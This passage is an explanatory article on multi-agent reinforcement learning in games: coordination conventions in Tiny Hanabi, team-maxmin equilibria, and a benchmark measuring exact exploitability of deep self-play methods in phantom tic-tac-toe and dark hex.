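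Pairing player 0 from one run with player 1 from another is also a useful test. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, but this is not generally true of cooperative games. Suppose one run has learned Gambit's equilibrium. In the other run, player 0 plays a1 with d0 and a0 with d1, and player 1 answers a0 correctly but always answers a2 with a0. Each run's own pair averages 9, and both mixed pairs average 6.5.

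The same thing happens in full Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports two-player results for IPPO, in which each player runs PPO independently. IPPO scores 24.53 with the partner it trained with, but 15.63 when players from separate runs meet. A modified version, IPPO+HE, scores 24.48 with its training partner and 24.43 across runs, so the loss is avoidable. Scores with a familiar partner are now close to the maximum. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos, a program that adds search during play, averages 24.654 and scores a perfect 25 in 77.5 per cent of two-player games.

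Private conventions help explain why a new partner can be a problem. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a hint about red or yellow cards meant that the partner should play their newest card, and the partner did so more than 80 per cent of the time. A partner who hasn't learned this convention would take the hint literally.

### How often independent learners succeed

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained tabular independent Q-learners on Tiny Hanabi with 100 seeds and got an average score of about 9.5. A pair of deterministic policies that doesn't average 10 can average at most 9, so if the 9.5 was measured without exploration at the end of training, at least about half of the runs found the best convention.

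Sokota and colleagues tested independent learners on six games of this kind, including this one. They tuned each method over nine settings and averaged the results over 32 runs. Independent Q-learning solved three of the six games, three more elaborate methods solved four each, and an actor-critic method solved only one. Larger games are harder. In a trading game with 12 items and 12 possible messages, none of these methods found an optimal strategy in any of 32 runs, while Sokota and colleagues' own method found one in 30.

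At the start of training, while player 1 still answers at random, the safe move a1 earns player 0 an average of 5.33 with either card. With d0, the other two moves earn 3.33 each. With d1, a0 earns 3.33 and a2 earns 1.67. Player 0 therefore shifts towards a1 first and plays a0 and a2 mostly as random experiments. It plays these equally often with both cards, so player 1 can't infer the card from them. Whether a useful signal emerges then depends partly on chance.

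Exploration also makes learned signals less reliable. Suppose player 0 knows the best convention but makes a random move 30 per cent of the time. Player 0 then plays a0 with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 when holding d1 and 0.1 when holding d0. After a0, player 1 can be only 0.8/0.9 = 89 per cent sure of d1. Player 1's exploration favours a1, because a wrong answer to a1 still scores 4, while a wrong answer to a0 or a2 scores 0. If player 1 explores more than half the time, a1 has a higher average payoff for player 0 than the correct signal, even when player 1 has learned every answer.

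Hu and Foerster removed the exploration noise from player 0's signals by showing player 1, during training, the move that player 0 would have made without exploring. Player 0 still plays the random move when it explores. With this change the average rose to 9.97, which by the same reasoning means that at least 97 per cent of the runs found the best convention. After training, player 0 no longer explores, so player 1 needs only the actual move.

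Another remedy is to let the agents take turns learning. *MA2QL* (2022) tests this in a game where two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time. They score 11, the best outcome, if both choose A, but −30 if one chooses A and the other B. Independent Q-learners settle on C, because A looks bad while the partner may still choose B, whereas agents that take turns learn to choose A. In Tiny Hanabi, however, taking turns can't move a pair away from Gambit's equilibrium, because neither player can improve while the other stays fixed.

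### Choosing whole plans together

Foerster et al. and Sokota et al. build on a method that Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published in 2013. The method treats the two players as one by imagining a coordinator that sees only public information. In Tiny Hanabi, the coordinator first chooses one of nine plans for player 0, such as "a2 with d0, a0 with d1". After seeing player 0's move, it chooses one of nine plans for player 1, again with an action for each card. Because the coordinator uses no private information, both players can run identical copies of it and follow its instructions.

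Because the coordinator explores by changing player 0's whole plan, player 1 knows the plan behind every move. If the plan uses a0 only for d1, a0 reveals d1 even when the plan is an experiment. Ordinary Q-learning on the coordinator's problem solved all six small games. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of private situations. Two-player Hanabi starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible combinations of hands, so Foerster and colleagues had to approximate the beliefs and plans. Sokota and colleagues report that the method doesn't solve Tiny Hanabi with those approximations.

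### A team with an opponent

Coordination is harder if a third player is trying to exploit the pair. Aristi Reina, Issleib and von Stengel (2026), in *Machine Learning in a Social Deduction Game*, analyse a game in which players 1 and 2 form a team and player 3 tries to minimise their payoff. All three choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The team's payoffs, with ε as a small positive number, are:

| Player 3 chooses | Team plays (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
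|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 − ε | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The team gets nothing unless its members choose different numbers. The game has three Nash equilibria:

- The team plays (0, 1), player 3 chooses 1, and the team gets 4.
- The team plays (1, 0), player 3 chooses 0, and the team gets 4 − ε.
- All three players mix roughly evenly. The team members then choose the same number about half the time, and the team averages about 2.5.

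The standard benchmark for such games is the team-maxmin payoff, the most that the team can guarantee against any opponent when its members randomise independently. If p and q are the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose 1, and r is the same probability for player 3, this payoff is

max over p and q of (min over r of U(p, q, r)),

where U is the team's average payoff. Here the answer is 4, which the team secures by playing (0, 1). A team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the team plays strategies that achieve this maximum. Von Stengel and Daphne Koller showed in 1997 that one always exists when a team faces a single opponent. No Nash equilibrium gives the team more, because player 3's best response always holds the team to the lowest payoff that its strategies allow. When both sides are teams, there is in general no unique solution of this kind.

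Replicator dynamics, in which better moves gain probability, can still settle on the equilibrium worth 4 − ε. Suppose ε = 0.5, player 1 starts by choosing 1 with probability 0.65, and player 2 starts by choosing 1 with probability 0.35. If player 1 chooses 1, the team scores only when player 2 chooses 0, and then it scores at least 3.5, so the expected payoff is at least 0.65 · 3.5 = 2.275. If player 1 chooses 0, the team scores only when player 2 chooses 1, and the expected payoff is at most 0.35 · 6 = 2.1. Player 1 therefore moves towards 1 whatever player 3 does. Likewise, player 2 moves towards 0, and each shift increases the other player's incentive to shift. Player 3 learns to choose 0, and the team ends with 3.5. If all three players instead start by choosing 0 and 1 with equal probability, the team reaches the equilibrium worth 4.

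Once the team is at (1, 0), a member who switches alone lowers the payoff to 0, so the state is stable, much like pooling on quiche in the signalling game. To reach (0, 1), both members must switch at about the same time, so the team needs either a learner that evaluates their moves jointly or some way to agree on a change.

With shared randomness, the team can do better than 4. If ε = 0 and the team uses a coin flip hidden from player 3 to choose between (0, 1) and (1, 0), it averages 5 whatever player 3 does. Members who randomise separately can't do this, because they would sometimes both choose 0 or both choose 1. A single player who forgets an earlier choice has the same problem, and von Stengel and Koller also used team-maxmin strategies to analyse such players. Foerster and colleagues' agents share a random seed so they can all explore the same plan, and a team could use a seed hidden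 from player 3 in place of the coin.

Aristi Reina and colleagues ran into coordination problems in a much larger game, Temple of Terror. Each player is secretly an attacker or a defender. The attackers win by uncovering all the gold cards and the defenders by uncovering all the fire cards. Players declare their cards each round and may lie. The words have no built-in meaning, so any equilibrium has a counterpart with "gold" and "fire" swapped, as long as the rules don't limit the numbers that players can declare. In repeated attempts with a neural version of CFR, truthful declarations never emerged without outside help. The researchers suspect that the learners had too little information about past play and couldn't find changes that several team members had to make together. The learners did better when the attackers were required to tell the truth.

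## Phantom tic-tac-toe and dark hex: measuring deep self-play exactly

Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. Like one-card poker, it is a two-player zero-sum game, but its tree has about 20 billion positions. Solvers can only approximate an equilibrium of a game this large, but a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against a given strategy. Rudolph and colleagues used this calculation to compare seven deep-learning methods over 7,000 training runs.

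### Hidden moves

Players take turns trying to claim a cell of the grid and learn only whether the attempt succeeded. Suppose player 1 takes the centre. Player 2's first information set contains nine positions, one for each cell that player 1 could have taken. If player 2 tries a corner and succeeds, eight of them remain possible. If player 2 tries the centre, the attempt fails and player 2 knows exactly where player 1's mark is. Player 2 then picks another cell under the classical rules, but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

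Dark hex hides the moves of Hex in the same way. The 3-by-3 board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Player 1 tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and player 2 tries to connect the left edge to the right. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws.

The fifth game in the comparison is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns bidding on how many of the four dice show a certain face, and each bid must be higher than the last. Instead of bidding, a player can call "liar". The bidder then wins if the bid was true; otherwise the caller wins.

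| Game | Positions | Information sets | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

Liar's Dice has 20 possible bids. Because bids must rise, each subset of them corresponds to exactly one bidding history, so there are 2²⁰ histories. Each player has 15 distinguishable rolls, which gives 15 · 2²⁰ information sets and 225 · 2²⁰ positions.

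A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Ordinary tic-tac-toe is a draw with good play, so hiding the moves raises player 1's average score from 0 to two-thirds. In abrupt dark hex, a value of 0.384 means player 1 wins about 69 per cent of games.

In classical dark hex, player 1 can force a win without randomising. Rudolph and colleagues give a strategy that lists, for each information set, the cells to try in order. The list is one longer than the number of opposing pieces player 1 hasn't located, so at least one of the cells is always free. The strategy has a value of exactly 1 against an opponent who moves at random. Since a random opponent plays every possible sequence of moves with positive probability, the strategy can't lose to any opponent. It doesn't work under the abrupt rules, where a failed attempt costs a turn, and they suspect that no such strategy exists on a 4-by-4 board.

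### An exact best response in under a minute

A best response is much easier to find than an equilibrium. The opponent's strategy is fixed, so the computer can optimise one information set at a time, starting from the end of the game. For a neural network that plays both sides, the calculation uses the sequence form from one-card poker:

1. Run the network at every information set and convert its probabilities into realization plans, x for player 1 and y for player 2.
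2. Calculate g₁ = Ay, where A is player 1's payoff matrix. Each entry of g₁ is the payoff that player 1 collects at the leaves where a certain sequence ends, weighted by the probability that player 2 and chance make the moves that lead there. Calculate g₂ = −Aᵀx for player 2.
3. Go backwards through player 1's information sets. For each move, add its entry in g₁ to the values of the information sets that can follow it. Keep the largest total and pass it back to the move that led there. Do the same for player 2 with g₂.

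Exploitability is half the sum of the two final values. It equals the average winnings of a perfect opponent who plays half the games on each side, so the worst possible score in these games is 1.

The first and third steps go through a few million information sets. The second takes most of the time because it covers the leaves of the whole tree. A would be too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed. It splits the work among processor cores by the 81 pairs of opening attempts and uses 18 memory buffers so that the cores don't overwrite each other's results.

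On a 24-core processor, computing a best response takes 27 seconds in either version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 seconds in either version of dark hex. For phantom tic-tac-toe, that is about 740 million positions a second, or 30 million per core. Across these four games, the time ranges from roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the machine and the game. Liar's Dice takes 11 seconds, because the bids are public and the dice are independent, so the program doesn't have to treat each of the 225 pairs of rolls separately. OpenSpiel's best-response routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

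An equilibrium requires many passes of this kind, because both strategies keep changing. Rudolph and colleagues ran several solvers on tables for 512 iterations. If an iteration takes about as long as a best response, that is almost four hours for phantom tic-tac-toe. The exploitabilities were:

| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.0108 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
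| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.0162 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.193 | 0.0296 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |

Discounted CFR shrinks old regrets, so early mistakes count for less. In classical dark hex, every method brought the error below one in a million. The formula given with these figures adds the two players' gains without halving them, so the figures may be up to twice as large as on the scale used for the learners. On either scale, they measure the approximate equilibrium's error exactly.

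### Seven learning methods

The methods in the comparison come from several families:

- **Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP)** trains two networks per player. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, one learns a best response by deep Q-learning, and the other learns to imitate the player's past best responses, which approximates the average strategy that fictitious play needs.
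- **PSRO** adds one learned best response at a time to a smaller game and solves that game.
- **ESCHER** is a version of CFR with neural networks. Sampled CFR normally divides each payoff by the probability of the sampled moves, so a path of nine moves with probability 1/3 each multiplies the payoff by almost 20,000. ESCHER avoids this with a network that estimates the value of each position, but has to collect its data with a fixed, uniform strategy.
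- **R-NaD** solves a series of games with a regularised payoff.
- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** raises the probability of moves that did better than average, but limits the change in each update.
- **Phasic policy gradient (PPG)** alternates PPO-style updates with phases that give its value estimates extra training while a penalty holds the strategy in place.
- **Magnetic mirror descent** is, in this implementation, PPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the previous strategy.

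PPO's limit works through its objective. Let r be the new probability of a move divided by the old one, and let A be the move's estimated advantage over the average. PPO maximises the average of

min(r · A, clip(r) · A),

where clip(r) keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a good move with a probability of 0.20 gains nothing more once its probability reaches 0.22, so one batch of lucky games can't change the strategy much. PPO also adds an entropy bonus for randomising.

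Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO and PPG, like magnetic mirror descent, maximise the payoff, reward randomness and limit the size of each step. Magnetic mirror descent had already done well in games of this kind. They conjectured that, with proper tuning, such generic methods are as good as or better than deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, best-response populations (such as PSRO) or CFR, and called this the policy gradient hypothesis.

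### The experiment and its results

For each of the 35 combinations of game and method, the team tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They produced the settings by multiplying the default values by random powers of two, mostly between 1/8 and 8. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used the same network architecture, with three layers of 512 units.

The top setting in such a search often scores well partly by luck, so the team reran the best five settings for each combination with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The whole study used more than 345,000 hours of processor time, about two days per run on a single core.

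PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD nearly or fully matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did badly in both versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and in abrupt dark hex. In classical dark hex, it found an equilibrium with several settings, but only for some seeds.

In phantom tic-tac-toe, PSRO's median setting had an exploitability of 0.99, almost the worst possible, and only a tenth of the settings did better than 0.79. When the team let PSRO train each best response for up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000, the threshold for the best tenth worsened to 0.88, perhaps because longer training for each response left time for fewer responses.

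The team also played the methods against each other, using each method's setting with the lowest median exploitability. The ranking was similar. The three generic methods beat or matched the others and were about even among themselves.

In phantom tic-tac-toe and abrupt dark hex, the best table-based solvers were still far ahead of deep self-play. In a check against earlier work, the team's version of magnetic mirror descent had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in the first game and 0.20 in the second. These figures are in the same range as those for table-based fictitious play, but hundreds of times those for discounted CFR. Discounted CFR has the advantage of going through the whole tree in every iteration, while a learner trains for only 10 million steps. Abrupt dark hex has 27 million information sets, so at least 17 million of them never come up in training, and the network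 has to generalise from those it encountered.

### Limits of the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have established their hypothesis. They caution that they tested only five games, four of them similar, and that the ranking of the methods varied from game to game.

The comparison includes only one version each of fictitious play, PSRO and CFR, although dozens of others exist. NFSP and PSRO are the original versions, from 2016 and 2017. Researchers have kept improving neural CFR in particular, and *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) presents a newer version than ESCHER.

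The results also depend on the limit of 10 million steps and on the range of settings. In preliminary experiments, every method kept improving after 10 million steps, so a slower method might catch up with more training.

The starting points of the search weren't equally favourable either. NFSP's default settings came from an example for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. The generic methods started with an entropy bonus of 0.05, taken from earlier work by Samuel Sokota, who is also an author of the comparison. That work had included phantom tic-tac-toe and abrupt dark hex. A search over factors of eight can correct for some of this, but not for several poor defaults at once. The same explanation doesn't apply to ESCHER, whose defaults came from phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger dark hex.

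### Why ordinary self-play didn't go in circles

Before this study, most researchers thought ordinary self-play fails in games with hidden information, and papers usually included PPO only as a weak baseline. Theory seemed to support this view, since unregularised policy-gradient learners circle the equilibrium or spiral away from it. In MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, Sokota says researchers had taken for granted that game-theoretic methods were better. He partly blames a lack of engineering work, because it was hard to tell which methods worked without exact measurements.

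The entropy bonus explains most of the apparent contradiction. In one-card poker it turned the learners' circle into a spiral that ends near the equilibrium, but only when the bonus was strong enough. Rudolph and colleagues found the best average results with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01, because their developers had single-agent problems in mind. A researcher who ran PPO with the default settings would have seen it fail, and could easily have concluded that PPO was unsuitable.

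The bonus also biases the result, but in one-card poker the bias at a temperature of 0.05 was only 0.007 on the halved scale. Although the payoffs aren't directly comparable, an error of about that size is small next to the error of 0.14 that a neural network still has after 10 million steps. The bias would matter more for a learner that had almost solved the game.

Some theory also supports the good results. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the number of states. Those proofs don't cover neural networks, and Fan and Farina note that PPO with neural networks has no general convergence theorem.

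*BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) trained PPO and a parallel form of Q-learning on two tiny games, Kuhn and Leduc poker, for 10 million samples. Both methods tended to oscillate. Using them to learn the best responses in NFSP gave better results in both games, though still short of optimal in Leduc. But the paper's listed PPO settings appear to include no entropy bonus, and theory predicts cycling in roughly this case. The experiment is therefore evidence against untuned PPO, while the hypothesis is about tuned PPO.

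### Work that followed in 2026

The comparison appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. Ian Gemp, a game theorist at Google DeepMind who wasn't involved, told MIT EECS that it showed the value of modernising classical tools. Several groups have since built on it or tested its limits.

Fan and Farina improved PPO itself. PPO judges a move partly by the sampled moves that come after it. In matching pennies, if player 2 mixes evenly, heads and tails are equally good for player 1, but the payoff in any single game is 1 or −1, depending on what player 2 shows. Better value estimates don't remove this noise, because players in equilibrium keep randomising. Their method, VRPO, averages over all the moves that could come next instead of using the sampled one. In abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, abrupt dark hex and Liar's Dice, its exploitability was more than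 15 per cent lower than that of any tuned baseline, for about 5 per cent more computation. All the baselines were policy-gradient methods, so the experiments didn't retest such methods against CFR or fictitious play. Gabriele Farina is also an author of both papers.

Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* that the benchmark's games require little exploration, since any sequence of legal moves soon ends in a win, a loss or a draw. They built longer versions in which a player has to walk across a grid to the right square to make each move, and forfeits if time runs out. The opponent can't see the walk, so only the probability of ending on each square matters. The computer can therefore reduce a strategy for the long game to one for the short game and calculate its exploitability exactly.

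In such games the entropy bonus is a problem because it rewards random walks, which nearly always end in a forfeit. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaced the bonus with a pull towards a moving average of the network's own past weights. As the network learns to avoid bad moves, the average stops pulling it towards them. In a rock-paper-scissors game with walking, PPO with a steadily decreasing entropy bonus learned nothing for about 7 million steps, while the EMAgnet version converged within 2 million. In the same game without walking, the two ended up about equal.

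*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) used the exact best-response program to test agents that learn a model of the game and then practise inside it. In phantom tic-tac-toe, R-NaD with such a model matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD after about a quarter as many real moves.

Policy-gradient self-play has also continued to scale. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a large real-time strategy game, where nobody can compute exploitability exactly.

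### Small benchmarks and large games

Before this benchmark, researchers mostly reported exact exploitability for Leduc poker and similar games, all with fewer than 25,000 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test a different skill from large ones. In a tiny game, a learner visits the same few information sets repeatedly and has to get the probabilities there almost exactly right, while in a large game it has to play reasonably well at information sets it has never seen. With 10 million samples, a learner sees each of Kuhn poker's 12 information sets about 800,000 times on average, but each of abrupt dark hex's 27 million less than once.

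The ranking of methods can change as a result. Reddi and colleagues found that NFSP did better than plain PPO in Kuhn and Leduc. In the five larger games, PPO usually did better. The two studies used different settings, so game size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Holeček and Lisý give a cleaner comparison, because they used the same code throughout. In small games, magnetic mirror descent converged faster than R-NaD. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, R-NaD did much better after the same amount of training, with an estimated sum of exploitabilities of 0.36 against 0.73. In a small version of Battleship, magnetic mirror descent did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

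Phantom tic-tac-toe is much smaller than Stratego or no-limit poker and ends after a few moves, so its ranking may not carry over to games that last hundreds of moves.

When researchers can't calculate an agent's exploitability exactly, they freeze the agent and train a new one against it. The new agent's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. Playing agents against each other can rank them differently. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) compared four methods in a simple fighting game. The moving-average version of PPO beat both ordinary versions, but agents trained to exploit it won more than those trained against any other method. The difference from the ordinary versions wasn't statistically significant, and they tuned the methods only lightly.

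The fighting game also contains a special attack that requires holding a button for 15 steps in a row and then choosing a direction. A random player does this about once in 100,000 attempts, and none of the methods learned to use it consistently. McDonald and colleagues suspect that a stronger entropy bonus, which helps in the small benchmarks, would make the attack even harder to learn.

### What exact exploitability leaves out

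Even exact exploitability reflects only the part of a strategy that an opponent can reach. If a phantom tic-tac-toe learner always opens in the centre, no opponent can test how it would play after the other eight openings. Those openings lead to roughly eight-ninths of its information sets as player 1, and its play there could be terrible without changing its exploitability.

Classical dark hex is an extreme case because player 1 can force a win. A perfect player 1 beats any learner playing as player 2, so that half of the formula is constant. Exploitability then equals the probability that a perfect player 2 beats the learner's player 1. The learner's strategy as player 2 doesn't affect the score, so claiming cells at random in that role scores the same as defending well and winning whenever player 1 makes a mistake.

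Head-to-head games measure good defence only against the mistakes that learned opponents happen to make. Information-set regret, which exposed the bad answers in Guess-the-Ace, would test defence against other mistakes more directly. The usual kind of neural network gives every legal move a positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at every information set, and another pass through the tree could compute the regret. Rudolph and colleagues report only exploitability and head-to-head payoffs.
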